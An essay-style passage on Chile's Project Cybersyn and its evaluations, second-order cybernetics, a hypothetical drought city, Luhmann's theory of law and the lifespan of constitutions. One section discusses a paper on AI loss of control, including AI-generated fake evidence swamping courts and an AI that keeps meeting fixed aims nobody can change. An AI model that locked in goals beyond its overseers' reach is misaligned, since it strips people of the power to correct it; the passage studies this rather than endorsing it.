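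The second part, Cyberstride, was software that checked the factories' figures for signs of trouble. It used a Bayesian method, which weighs several explanations of a new figure and revises their probabilities as more figures come in. A drop in output might be a passing anomaly, a lasting step down or the start of a trend. Suppose, as an invented example, that a mill normally weaves 100 bolts of cloth a day and one day reports 80. The program puts the chance of a passing anomaly at 80 percent and the chance of a lasting drop at 20 percent. The next day the mill reports 81. A second low figure has a 5 percent chance if the trouble was passing and a 90 percent chance if it is lasting, so the probability of a lasting drop becomes

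(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18/0.22 ≈ 0.82

Two days of figures would justify a warning, while a monthly report might not show the problem for weeks.

Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972, but the system was slow. The state computer agency could spare time on only one of its four mainframes. Delays on the first machine exceeded 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook *Project Cybersyn* (2022), concludes from Medina's book that the delays made Cyberstride a complete failure as an early warning system. The delays also gave busy factory managers little reason to send their figures on time.

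The third part, CHECO, was a computer simulation of the Chilean economy, meant to let officials try out a policy before adopting it. Ron Anderton, an engineer in England, did most of the work, and a team in Chile checked his calculations. When they tested the simulation with national statistics, it performed badly, which they blamed on the statistics being from different dates. CHECO never got past the experimental stage. Shalizi notes that Medina mentions no decision-maker who consulted it.

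The fourth part, the operations room, is the one people remember. It was hexagonal and had seven fiberglass chairs with large armrest buttons that changed the displays. Slide projectors behind the wall showed charts that graphic designers had drawn by hand, and no computer was connected to the screens. Allende tried one of the chairs on December 30, 1972, but the room remained a prototype.

### How a warning was supposed to travel

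Before a factory could join the system, engineers visited it, drew a flowchart of its production and chose about five variables to track, such as output or the use of raw materials. One variable was "social unease", which they measured as the share of employees absent on a given day. They also set an acceptable range for each variable and decided how long the factory had to correct a problem by itself.

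Suppose the engineers set the mill's acceptable range at 90 to 110 bolts a day and its recovery time at five days. The mill telexes its daily output to Santiago. If the figure is within the range and shows no trend, Cyberstride discards it, so nobody in the government reads it. If the figure falls to 80, the program sends an algedonic alarm only to the mill's interventor, who can repair the looms, find more cotton or change the shifts without asking anyone.

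If output is still low after five days, the alarm goes to the CORFO committee for the textile sector. If the committee cannot solve the problem, the alarm goes to CORFO's general managers, who can meet in the operations room to move resources from other industries. The most senior managers intervene only if that fails. Beer called the choice of recovery times "designing freedom", because a longer time gives the interventor more independence but delays government action.

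In practice, the interventors had little of this freedom. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office processed the data each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the interventors. Medina's book, which Shalizi quotes, says that the staff alerted the factory, the telex room and the project's director at the same time. The accounts differ on whether the staff told the factory, but in both the government learned of the problem immediately. Only a delay protected the interventors' independence, and the staff could remove it without changing any equipment.

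By May 1973, according to Medina, Cybersyn included 26.7 percent of the nationalized industries, and these earned half of the sector's revenue. The figure comes from Allende's annual message to Congress and counts any industry that had joined "to some degree", so it probably overstates how much of the economy the system regulated.

### The truckers' strike

Forty thousand truck owners went on strike against the government in October 1972. They refused to carry food, fuel and raw materials, and they blocked roads, sometimes violently. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them. According to Medina, the United States government gave the strikers substantial financial support.

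During the truck strike, Flores proposed a central command center in the presidential palace, with others for sectors such as transportation, energy and food, and linked them by telex. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used it to find out which roads were open, where fuel was running out and which trucks they could still send. One CORFO official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 were on strike. After the strike ended on November 2, Allende made Flores minister of the economy.

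Medina reports that both the team and outsiders who used the network agreed that it helped the government survive. But she distinguishes the network from the system Beer designed. Beer had said that Cybersyn would work only as a whole, and the government had used one component of it. Shalizi goes further, arguing that the officials made no use of Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle, and that telegrams would have served as well. He also rejects the popular story that the network broke the strike. Allende ended it with a political compromise that brought senior military officers into his cabinet, and the network helped by giving him time and a better bargaining position.

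Shalizi is right about the software, but he may go too far in denying that any cybernetic principle was involved. The command centers received reports of disturbances and responded within hours, which is feedback in the ordinary sense. But governments did this long before cybernetics, and it is little evidence of whether Beer's five systems are the right ones.

### Did it protect factories?

In *Networked Information and Industrial Output* (2026), the economist Sebastian Edwards tries to measure what Cybersyn achieved during the strike, using monthly data for twenty industrial sectors. The strike cut total industrial output by about 9 percent. To learn whether anything reduced the loss in particular sectors, he had to estimate how much each would have produced if the trucks had stopped and nobody had helped.

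He did this with a calibrated CES–Leontief model, whose name combines two standard ways to describe production. A Leontief function assumes that a factory needs its inputs in fixed proportions:

*Y* = min(*x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …)

Here *Y* is output, *x*₁ is the amount of the first input that arrives, and *a*₁ is the amount of that input needed for each unit of output. A bakery with flour for 600 loaves and fuel for 750 can bake only 600. In a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function, a producer can partly replace one input with another, as when a factory that cannot get trucks sends goods by rail. Calibrating a model means choosing its numbers to fit known facts about the economy.

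The four sectors that the government had designated as priorities did, on average, 17 index points better than the model predicted. For example, if normal output is 100, a sector predicted to fall to 75 would have fallen only to 92.

Edwards then used a permutation test to check how easily chance could produce the gap between priority and other sectors. The test reassigns the "priority" label to sectors at random many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the actual one. The actual gap was at the 90th percentile, so *p* = 0.100. If the test covered all 4,845 ways to choose four sectors out of twenty, about 485 would show a gap at least that large. This result is suggestive, but most economists would want stronger evidence.

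The bigger difficulty is identifying what caused the gap, because Edwards compares sectors by priority, and a priority sector could receive several kinds of help at once. The protection was concentrated in sectors with state-owned enterprises, simple supply chains and military support for distribution. A state-owned plant with one supplier and an army convoy might have kept running with an ordinary telephone instead of the network. Isolating the network's effect would require comparing similar sectors that differed mainly in their use of it. The model's estimates of how much each sector depended on trucks could also be wrong, in which case some of the 17-point gap would be prediction error.

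In food and beverages, where Edwards judges the need for coordination was greatest, priority status gave no measurable protection. If better information kept factories running, it should have helped most there. Perhaps officials knew from the network where food was needed but had too few trucks to deliver it. In Ashby's terms, they could distinguish more disturbances than they had responses for.

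Edwards calls his results "a partial vindication" of Cybersyn, but they better support the claim that the emergency effort as a whole probably protected some factories that were easy to protect. They provide almost no evidence about Cyberstride, because people would have noticed the truck stoppage without it.

### An economy outside the model

Flores and Beer drew opposite conclusions from the strike. As minister of the economy, Flores came to think that technology could do little about inflation, falling copper prices or the risk of a coup. Beer thought that cybernetics should now cover distribution and consumption as well as production. In Medina's account, they had almost stopped working together by February 1973.

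Inflation supports Flores's view. Allende's economists believed that large firms had idle capacity and big profits, so the government could raise wages, print money and freeze prices, and the firms would produce more. The plan seemed to work in 1971. Then factories reached full capacity and demand kept growing. In *The Debauchery of Currency and Inflation* (2023), Edwards puts annualized six-month inflation in mid-1973 at almost 1,600 percent, which means prices roughly quadrupled in six months. Because the government strictly controlled official prices, shops emptied and black markets spread.

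A mill could weave its usual 100 bolts of cloth a day, within its normal range, and trigger no alarm while dealers hoarded the cloth and sold it at many times the legal price. The team tracked flows of materials and goods, but the government's own spending and price controls caused much of the economic damage, and an interventor could not change those. Beer later admitted that the model could not adequately represent the changes in economic management under Allende.

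Nationalization itself also caused problems. *When the State Takes Over* (González and Prem, 2026) uses annual reports that firms had to file with a regulator to study 71 large Chilean firms from 1967 to 1973. It compares changes in performance at nationalized firms with changes at private firms in the same sector, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes much of the influence of inflation and strikes, which affected both groups.

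Return on assets, profit divided by the value of what a firm owns, fell 11 percentage points more in the nationalized firms, or about 60 percent of their earlier returns. The losses were concentrated in manufacturing, where political conflict was fiercest, and González and Prem found no such effect in strategic industries or natural resources. The nationalized firms also stopped importing, which suggests that lost foreign business ties explain part of the decline. The United States had cut its aid and opposed new international lending to Chile, so some of the damage attributed to state ownership may have come from how foreign governments and banks reacted to it.

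These results suggest how much a better information system would have had to overcome, but they cannot be used to judge Cybersyn itself, which covered only some nationalized firms and for a short time. Elections provided another kind of feedback. In the 1973 congressional election, Socialist and Communist candidates did about 2 percentage points worse in municipalities with greater exposure to nationalized firms, reflecting objections among voters that none of the factory indicators recorded.

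### Control, participation and publicity

Critics at the time accused Cybersyn of giving the government too much power. The Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* ran the headline "Popular Unity Controls Us by Computer", referring to Allende's coalition, and in Britain *New Scientist* and *Science for People* published similar criticism. Much of the press coverage was exaggerated, because a slow program that followed about five variables per plant could not control anyone. Beer nevertheless warned that the tools could become "instruments of oppression" if governments used them separately. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

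Shalizi makes a narrower version of the charge. All the computing was done on one machine in the capital, and the system did nothing to decentralize control or involve workers. When it found a problem, managers and officials had to scramble for a solution as usual. He compares it to what businesses now call a dashboard, whose politics depend on who can see it and who may act on it.

Beer defended the system by saying that workers would run it. He wanted them to build the models of their own factories because he believed that people who spent their lives working in a plant knew it best. The team planned simple operations rooms for factories, with blackboards instead of screens, and drew up training programs. At MADEMSA, which made electrical appliances, employees used the production indicators as a basis for bonuses and to encourage collective output, but the factory dropped the project when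 its interventor left.

Elsewhere the plan mostly failed. Medina found that engineers told to consult workers' committees often talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers, and that most workers never knew the system existed. Tomás Kohn, who modeled textile factories for the project, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by its central idea. They accepted it as a tool for making traditional management more effective. A few more years might have changed this, but the project's record supports Shalizi's side of the argument.

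Beer also planned Project Cyberfolk to hear from citizens directly. A sample of households would get algedonic meters, dials for showing pleasure or displeasure during televised political speeches. The government or the television studio would see the total immediately, so the government could respond to public anger before having to repress it. The team built only a handful of prototypes.

A government can learn from a dial that people are unhappy, but not what they want. An average reading in the middle could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the country is delighted and the other half furious. The second was closer to the truth in Chile. Citizens could react to a speech only after the government had chosen its subject.

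The planning theorist Werner Ulrich argued that Cybersyn's design had no place for purposes set by citizens. Allende's demand for participation and Beer's plans for worker-built models count somewhat against this, but Beer's plans would mainly have let workers decide how to describe and improve production. Ulrich's criticism seems fair for the design as it stood, because neither the factory rooms nor the dials gave anyone a way to propose that the factory should make something else, or that the state should not own it.

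Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* dismisses the project as "a masterful branding effort". It argues that a small, ambitious faction in the government exploited a strike at the Yarur textile mill in 1971 to strengthen its own position. Beer did care about publicity. He urged the government to feature Cybersyn in its propaganda, and the folksinger Ángel Parra wrote "Litany for a Computer and a Baby About to Be Born" at his request. But the project also modelled production in more than a hundred industries, which branding alone would not have required. The criticism is most convincing when applied to the operations room, because photographs of it have made the project look far more finished than it was.

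### A disputed goal

The officials in the command centers saw the October strike as a disturbance. The truck owners were objecting to the goal those officials served, because they opposed nationalization and were trying to stop the government from creating a state trucking company. But a telex about a blocked road would read the same whether the cause was a landslide or a protest, and the "social unease" indicator would rise by the same amount whether workers were sick or on strike.

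The government's supporters all wanted socialism but disagreed about how to achieve it. In the late 1960s the Communist Party favored elections, while Allende's Socialist Party believed armed struggle was unavoidable. The government had a list of 91 large companies to nationalize, but workers then seized factories on their own initiative. Medina notes that fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the list. The Christian Democrats, meanwhile, wanted Congress to approve every takeover by law.

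Cybersyn could help a factory reach a target, but it could not settle which of these groups was right about who should own the factory. Beer believed that conflicts between the freedom of the parts and the needs of the whole could be resolved only at the top of the system. Allende had told him that the top was the people. But the people were divided, and Allende had won the presidency in 1970 with 36.6 percent of the vote.

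Allende hoped to settle the matter with a new constitution, which his government began drafting in 1972. The draft centered on state ownership of the means of production and central planning. In *Credibility and Precommitment in Socialist Constitutionalism*, Edwards (2026) compares it with the socialist constitutions of East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Allende intended to submit the draft to a plebiscite but never did, and the text disappeared for nearly two decades.

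The draft would have turned a disputed policy into a core goal. A later government could sell the factories under the existing constitution, but under the new one it would first have had to overcome a constitutional commitment to state ownership. A plebiscite would have given citizens a say in adopting that commitment, which is more than Cybersyn offered them. But it would also have let one majority make the choice harder for later majorities to reverse.

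The armed forces ended the dispute on September 11, 1973. Jets fired rockets at the presidential palace, and by 2 p.m. Allende was dead. Three days earlier he had asked the team to move the operations room into the palace, apparently to be closer to the center of the telex network. Military officers questioned members of the team about how the system worked, and one soldier stabbed the operations room's slides with a knife. The officers soon lost interest. The new government had little use for a system that regulated nationalized factories, because it was returning those factories to their former owners or selling them.

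## Second-order cybernetics and who sets a regulator's goals

In 1967, four years before Beer arrived in Chile, the anthropologist Margaret Mead told the first symposium of the American Society for Cybernetics to think about what the society was for. She had made the same suggestion in 1955 to the founders of a society for general systems theory, a related field that looks for principles common to all kinds of systems. According to *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes* (Sweeting, 2025), the founders laughed and asked, "You mean, that we should think about ourselves?"

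In her published address, *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, Mead (1968) asked how many members the new society wanted, from which groups, and how it could keep its membership from aging until young people no longer wanted to join. She also asked whether it should plan to disband in ten years. The founders could set an end date at the start and extend it later, as the parties to a contract can.

Most institutions continue until somebody gathers enough support to stop them. An institution with an end date stops unless its members agree that it is still worth having, so they have to reconsider its purpose even without a crisis. This works only if the people who run the institution can't extend the date by themselves.

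Mead said that an earlier proposal by Gregory Bateson, then her husband, had influenced her. Sweeting thinks she meant a 1944 letter in which Bateson planned a training program for anthropologists. He wanted new members to join slowly so that they would not destroy the founders' way of thinking. Mead worried instead about a society whose founders grew old.

The American Society for Cybernetics admits that her suggestion received little attention. Decades later, Ranulph Glanville, the society's president from 2009 to 2014, ran its conferences as conversations in which participants could change the agenda as they went.

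### Observed systems and observing systems

Mead had not given her talk a title. Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetician at the University of Illinois who was editing the proceedings, could not reach her because she was away on fieldwork, so he called it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics". He later used the same title for a book and a short paper. In *Second-order cybernetics*, Bernard Scott dates von Foerster's main distinction to 1974. It separates first-order cybernetics, which is the cybernetics of observed systems, from second-order cybernetics, which is the cybernetics of observing systems.

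An engineer doing first-order cybernetics describes the thermostat, the furnace and the room, but not herself. A second-order description includes her, because she chose to treat the room as the system and warmth as its goal. A landlord might instead treat the whole building as the system and a low fuel bill as its goal. Both descriptions fit the same equipment, so explaining why the thermostat's "goal" is 68°F requires knowing who is describing it and what they want.

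Von Foerster (1979), in *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, gave the example of judges who try to list the properties that make an object obscene. We would learn a lot about the judges from their list, and little about the objects. Similarly, when Cybersyn's engineers measured "social unease" by counting absent workers, they revealed what they thought unease was.

Von Foerster also borrowed the cybernetician Gordon Pask's distinction between an observer who states the system's purpose and one who enters the system and states his own. Von Foerster argued that a cybernetics of society has to allow the second, because if people don't set their own purpose, somebody else will set it for them.

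Klaus Krippendorff, who heard Mead speak in 1967, thought von Foerster had narrowed her point. In Sweeting's account, Krippendorff thought she was asking cyberneticians to accept responsibility for how their systems were changing society, while von Foerster wrote mostly about individuals and how they observe. Krippendorff's reading is more useful for thinking about government, because a citizen may understand that officials set the system's boundary and goal and still have no say in either.

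### The regress of goal-setters

Somebody outside a thermostat sets its goal. A second regulator could do this instead, for example by lowering the setting when fuel becomes expensive. But then somebody has to decide how much comfort the second regulator gives up for a given saving. A third regulator could do that, but it would need a goal too. If each regulator in a stack sets the goal of the one below it, the top regulator's goal has to come from outside the stack, however many regulators there are.

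The chemical firm's managers faced a similar regress when they looked for a standard by which to judge their aims. The regress here concerns who has the power to set a goal, rather than what justifies it. For example, a tenant may have an excellent reason to want a warmer room but no access to the thermostat.

In *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (2004), Glanville questions whether the stack describes control correctly. The thermostat's switch turns the boiler on and off, but the boiler's heat also turns the switch on and off. He argues that each controls the other, so "controller" and "controlled" are only roles that an observer assigns.

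Glanville is right that the thermostat and boiler affect each other, but the boiler cannot change the setting from 68°F to 60°F. Two sides can influence each other when only one can change the goal, so officials who respond promptly to complaints may be in a feedback loop with the public even though the public cannot change their aims.

He also argues that only an outside observer can see that a system has a goal, so from the inside "we can never know" whether it has one. This seems too strong. People who live under a rationing law can read it, and they can watch what officials do when the reservoir falls. They may misjudge the officials' real aims, but they can still learn something about them.

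### Two ways out, tried on a city

A hypothetical city of a million people has 18 billion liters of water in its reservoir and 150 days until the rains. To make the water last, the city can use at most 120 million liters a day, or 120 liters per person. A water board enforces the ration and the city council sets the board's aim, which raises the question of who sets the council's aim.

The city could end the regress with a final authority, such as a water commissioner whose decisions nobody can overrule. She could act quickly when a main bursts at night. But suppose households can manage on 90 liters per person a day. The remaining 30 million liters a day could keep the orchards alive or stay in the reservoir in case the rains come late. She can calculate the daily supply by dividing 18 billion liters by 150 days, but she would still have to decide between these two uses.

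Von Foerster (1991), in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, claimed that we can decide only questions that are "in principle undecidable". He meant that when rules determine an answer, as in arithmetic, nobody has a real choice to make. When no rule does, whoever answers makes a choice and is responsible for it. He thought hierarchies help people avoid this responsibility. In the city, an inspector who cuts off a household can say that he had orders, and the commissioner can say that the reservoir left her no choice, as if her decision about the orchards were a result of the division. If she is wrong about what the city needs, nobody has the power to correct her.

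The other solution is a circle in which the governed also regulate the regulator. Residents elect the council, the council directs the board, and the board rations the residents, so someone sets every goal and nobody is at the top.

The circle can correct mistakes, but a later correction leaves residents with less water. Suppose that on day 50 they elect a council that has promised them 150 liters each a day. If they notice the problem and reverse the decision on day 100, the city has 4.5 billion liters for the last 50 days, or 90 liters each a day. If they do so on day 120, they have 50 liters each a day for the last 30 days. How soon they notice depends partly on the board, which publishes the reservoir figures.

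Somebody also has to decide who belongs to the circle. Farmers downstream depend on the same river but don't vote in the city, so the council treats their need for water as an outside disturbance. A circle can't guarantee agreement either. Chileans voted regularly before 1973 and remained divided over who should own the factories.

The circle still seems better for a question like the orchards, because the people who live with the answer can change it. The city could combine the two by letting a commissioner act at once and residents dismiss her, but then she would no longer be a final authority. The circle also needs rules about who votes and when. Either the city holds those rules fixed, or residents can change them by voting, in which case one majority could vote to end elections.

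### Control as setting and getting goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who warn about losing control to AI rarely define control. They define it as the ability to choose goals that one could plausibly reach and that would not come about anyway, and then to reach them reliably. By this definition, people do not control the sunrise, because it happens whatever they do, or whether they win a lottery they play fairly, because they cannot win it reliably.

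On this account, being in control requires four things:

- The person or group must be able to set goals and change them later.
- The system they use must sense its surroundings, decide what to do and act, in a continuing loop.
- It must have enough responses for the disturbances it meets, as Ashby's law requires, and must actually use them. A city that owns water tankers but never sends them out does not have the variety it appears to have.
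- The goals of the system's parts must fit the goals of the whole.

Chin and colleagues stress that control depends on whose goals are being considered and at what level. A tourist stuck in traffic may lose control over whether they catch their flight but still save the holiday by booking a later flight.

They claim that AI far below superhuman level can cause people to lose control, even if the AI gains no control itself. In one example, AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, and judges keep all their formal powers but face more disturbances than they can handle. In other examples, recommendation systems change what people want by drawing them toward extremism, or people who rely on AI for a long time get worse at making decisions.

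Part of this claim follows from the definition. The owner of a broken thermostat also loses some control in this sense, and Chin and colleagues say that such losses have long existed. So these cases are not evidence that present-day AI could cause a permanent loss of control over society.

Under this definition, people can lose control even of an AI that works well. An AI might run the city's water and meet every aim the council gave it ten years ago, while nobody can now change those aims. The residents would have reliable water but would have lost control, because Chin and colleagues count the inability to change goals as a failure. An engineer who measured only how well the AI met its targets would miss that loss of control.

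They offer less help with choosing the highest aims. They sort goals into operational, tactical and strategic ones and place "ideals", such as an organization's mission, above them. They say people don't always consciously choose the beliefs and values that shape their strategic goals. That is probably true, but it doesn't help a city decide whose ideals should prevail.

### Preservation as the aim of politics

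Chin and colleagues ask who sets the goals that a system pursues. In *Governing progress*, Bardin and Ferrari (2022) object to making stability the goal at all. Drawing on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), they argue that social theorists take homeostasis, which physiologists use to describe how organisms keep their internal conditions stable, and turn it into a norm for what a society should aim for. Governing then means maintaining the existing order, and officials may change almost anything as long as the change helps to preserve that order.

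Bardin and Ferrari see this in neoliberal government, by which they mean governing people's behavior to keep markets working. Such a government can constantly adjust its rules without asking whether markets should decide so much. They acknowledge that Norbert Wiener, who named cybernetics, strongly criticized the belief that free competition regulates itself.

Simondon's alternative was metastability, a term from physics. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a speck of ice touches it, and then it freezes quickly. The liquid seems stable but has the potential to change state. Simondon thought that societies stay alive by keeping similar tensions, which let a small event or an invention lead to new norms. A perfect automaton, he wrote, "functions but does not become". In his view, governing should use existing stability as a base for further change.

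Suppose some neighborhoods in the rationed city start sharing kitchens and washhouses. A council that wants only to preserve the city's way of life would record lower demand and keep rationing water by household. One that followed Simondon would ask whether these neighborhoods had found a better way to live, and whether the household should still be the unit for rationing.

Bardin and Ferrari extend the criticism to second-order cybernetics, which they say still focuses mainly on a system's continued existence. That is plausible for the work on self-organization they cite, but less so for von Foerster, who wanted people to state their own purposes. Their alternative also offers no way to tell good new norms from terrible ones. They accept that it leaves politics "without a safety net" and treats failure and death as part of how a system works, which is easier to accept for a scholarly society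 with an end date than for a city.

### Stability, deliberation and evidence

Simondon thought that a society needs some homeostasis to hold together. People also need some stability to deliberate. Chin and colleagues give the example of a government that cannot convene because of a pandemic, or is too deadlocked to pass any bill. It still exists, but it can't set goals. If the city's taps run dry, its residents will spend their days waiting for tankers. They will probably vote for whoever promises water soonest and are unlikely to invent better norms.

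This argument justifies protecting what people need to argue and decide, such as water, physical safety and regular elections, but not permanently fixing the price of water or who owns the reservoir. Rulers have an incentive to obscure this difference. A commissioner can always say that debate must wait until the drought ends, and she may also have the power to decide when it has ended.

A different weakness in the case for second-order cybernetics is that the field has produced few testable results. Ashby could calculate how long a random search should take and build a machine that searched. Von Foerster's claim that the observer belongs in the description yields no specific prediction about how a regulator will behave. Glanville, who was sympathetic to the movement, wrote that it could be seen as a "rescue operation" for a field that was losing credibility by 1968. Sweeting reports that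 Paul Pangaro, who later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics, urged his colleagues in 2016 to stop just talking among themselves and work on a real problem.

Von Foerster's defenders could fairly reply that he was making an ethical claim about who is responsible for a goal, which no experiment could settle. But Mead's questions were partly empirical. Researchers could compare committees that have an end date with similar ones that don't, to see which reconsider their aims more often.

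## Law and constitutions in Luhmann's theory of closed systems

The German sociologist and lawyer Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) borrowed from von Foerster and reached the bleak conclusion that nobody sets a society's goals. In his theory, a modern society consists of separate systems, such as law, politics, science and the economy, and none of them can direct the rest. The theory also gives an exact account of how a system can keep one thing fixed while almost everything else in it changes.

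### From cells to communications

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, in the early 1970s to define what makes something alive. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, and the components keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. A cell, for example, turns nutrients into proteins and fats. Some of the proteins are enzymes that drive the cell's chemistry, and some of the fats form its membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart, and the cell needs the enzymes to repair the membrane. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars and gets its machines from other factories.

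Maturana and Varela distinguished a cell's organization, the relations that make it a living cell, from its structure, the particular parts it has at a given moment. A cell can replace nearly all its molecules and keep its organization, but it dies if it loses that organization.

Luhmann brought this idea into sociology in the early 1980s, treating communications rather than people as the components of society. In *Autopoiesis and the 'Relative Autonomy' of Law*, Baxter (1998) explains this with a court ruling. A judge relies on earlier rulings, and later judges can rely on hers, so lawyers keep making new law out of old law. The legal system also extends well beyond courts. Someone who shouts "get off my property" takes part in it because the demand appeals to a legal right.

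### A court and a rain cloud

Luhmann called law operationally closed, which means that legal operations arise only from earlier legal operations, though law reacts to its surroundings. Suppose a company in the drought country uses drones to seed clouds, so that rain falls on the farms that pay for it. Farmers downwind believe the company has taken their rain.

1. The drones fly for a year. Meteorologists publish papers about them and investors buy shares, but nothing has happened in the legal system, because nobody has claimed that the flights are legal or illegal.
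2. A farmer sues. Her lawyer can't simply argue that seeding is bad for the region, so he claims that the company "diverted" water without the permit that the water act requires.
3. The judge asks whether a cloud is a "source of water" under the act, and looks for an answer in old cases about rivers and wells.
4. A meteorologist testifies that seeding probably moved a tenth of the rain. The judge decides whether the rules of evidence admit her testimony and whether "probably" is good enough.
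5. The judge rules that the company needed a permit. Lawyers can now cite the ruling in a dispute about nets that catch fog.

The new technology has changed the law, but only through questions lawyers already knew how to ask. Real courts treat outside knowledge similarly. Baxter cites a 1993 decision in which the United States Supreme Court told trial judges to assess whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid. The Court added that scientists can revise their conclusions forever, whereas judges have to settle disputes quickly and finally. In 1997 it said that the legal definition of insanity need not match the psychiatric one.

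Luhmann used the term structural coupling for lasting links through which closed systems affect each other without merging. If the company and the farmers sign a contract to share the rain, an accountant will ask whether it is profitable and a judge will ask whether it is valid. The contract links the economy to the law, as property does. A constitution links law to politics, since politicians get their powers from it and judges treat it as the highest law.

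### The code and the programs

According to Luhmann, every such system has a code, a pair of opposed values that determines what belongs to it. Science uses true and false, and law uses legal and illegal. A legal system also has programs, which are the rules for applying the code to particular cases. They include constitutions, statutes, regulations, precedents and contracts.

A typical program has the form "if A, then B", where A is a fact and B is one of the two values, legal or illegal. For example, if someone diverts water without a permit, the diversion is illegal. Parliament can change the condition as often as it likes, perhaps to exempt cloud seeding. But if judges decided every case by which side stood to earn more, they would no longer be applying law.

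Luhmann's account is a more precise version of the idea of a fixed core with changing policies, because it specifies which part may change, which may not, and what would count as the end of the system. But the code by itself only distinguishes legal from illegal and sets no goal. Judges in a dictatorship use it as readily as judges in a democracy, and it could survive the repeal of every right in the drought country's constitution. Although that constitution is the government's core goal, Luhmann would classify it as a program, like the water tax. The question for lock-in is therefore which programs have become permanent.

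Luhmann argued that laws that seem to state goals, such as the rule that family courts must act in the best interests of the child, are still conditional. If the judge now expects the child to do better with her father, then giving him custody is legal, and it does not become illegal if the prediction turns out wrong. Luhmann distrusted such laws because judges predict the future poorly and their visible mistakes weaken the authority of courts. This is a problem for a self-regulating government, which would want many laws of this kind, such as a duty to keep household water above 100 liters a day. It would need to learn from results, which courts do not yet know when they decide.

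The code also has its own version of the regress of goal-setters. If someone asks whether the distinction between legal and illegal is itself legal, no statute can settle the question without relying on that distinction. In practice, lawyers stop the regress by continuing to use the distinction, which none of them chose.

### Why no center can steer a society

*Globalization or World Society?* (Luhmann, 1997) describes modern society as having neither a top nor a center. When parliament raises the water tax, for example, farmers see a higher cost, lawyers see a new duty to interpret or avoid, and engineers may see a reason to study cheaper pumps. Because each group connects causes and effects differently, Luhmann thought that nobody had a neutral position from which to plan for all of them. He also gave the real examples of physicists, who made the atomic bomb possible and left politicians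 to deal with the consequences, and doctors, who changed the population by becoming better at their work.

Luhmann thought the typical harm in such a society is neglect rather than exploitation. A person without identity papers may be unable to go to school, get regular work or use the courts, and each exclusion becomes an excuse for the next. Overthrowing a ruler would not end these exclusions, because nobody in power ordered them.

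Luhmann probably overstated how little governments can do. Some political scientists reply that governments steered national economies more effectively a few decades ago, and lost much of that ability because they allowed business to outgrow national borders. If so, political decisions explain the loss better than operational closure does. In *Forms of Societal Self-Steering*, Willke agrees with Luhmann that hierarchy cannot guide a whole society, but he thinks governments can influence the context in which other systems regulate themselves. For instance, a parliament cannot order botanists to discover wheat that survives drought, but it can pay for the research. Closure seems to limit how precisely governments can steer more than whether they can steer at all.

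Luhmann's theory is reassuring if true, because a group that cannot steer society cannot lock in its values forever. But he was describing societies in which different people run the courts, the markets and the laboratories. An AI that drafted rulings, set prices and allocated research funding would still have to work in each system's terms, but it could track the effects of one decision across all of them.

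A society without a center could also be locked in. Luhmann could not imagine another form of society replacing the present one, and he thought a return to older forms was likely only after a large catastrophe. If he was right, people may be stuck in a constantly changing society that nobody controls, much like MacAskill's endless cycle of boom and bust.

### Doubts about the theory

Maturana himself doubted that autopoiesis applied to societies. Molecules in a cell react to produce other molecules, but new rulings are written by judges, and a theory that places judges outside society leaves out the people for whom societies exist. Luhmann agreed that communication is impossible without human minds. In his account, only minds can prompt communication directly, while a physical event such as an earthquake can only destroy it unless someone notices the event and talks about it. But a thought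 is not yet a communication, and a judge cannot make law just by thinking. This reply shows that legal communication has an order of its own, but not that rulings produce each other as enzymes produce fats, so the comparison with cells is best taken as an analogy.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who debated Luhmann for decades, argued that Luhmann's theory leaves no room for criticism. Citizens can ask whether a law is just, and Habermas thought that free public argument could give them good answers. In Luhmann's theory, a protest against an unjust law is another communication for lawyers to sort as legal or illegal. Luhmann counted the critic as part of the society she describes, as von Foerster would have. He accepted that moral complaints are as justified as ever, but asked who would hear them and who could react if society does not control itself. This is a fair warning to reformers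 who assume that somebody is in charge. But a criticism can be correct even if nobody can act on it, and Luhmann himself was criticizing when he called neglect a calamity.

The theory is also difficult to test. Baxter points out that operational closure is true by definition, because Luhmann defines the legal system as all communications that use the legal code. Even a bribed judge would not refute the theory, since Luhmann could assign the bribe to the economy and the ruling to the law. Baxter thinks the theory can still prompt useful research, for example on how a medical idea changes when lawyers adopt it, though he says Luhmann did little of this detailed work. Narrower claims could be tested, for example by giving the same scientific evidence to judges who work under different rules of evidence and comparing their decisions.

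### How long written constitutions last

Written constitutions are easier to study because most have a clear beginning and end. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to record every constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They counted a document if it was called a constitution or basic law, declared itself the highest law, or created or suspended a branch of government. They found 792 constitutional systems, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force.

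They classed a change as an amendment if politicians followed the existing constitution's amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. These labels don't always reflect how much the text changed. South Korea has overhauled its constitution by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and announced a new constitution. On average, though, replacements changed far more. Across 92 features, new constitutions had a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replaced, while amended constitutions had a correlation of 0.98 with their earlier versions.

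Elkins and colleagues then used a survival model, which estimates the risk that a constitution still in force will end in a given year, and how that risk varies with its design and with events such as wars. The model can include constitutions that have not ended, since their age shows how long they have lasted so far. It suggested that more than half of all constitutions end before they are twenty years old. The book that followed, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than nineteen years.

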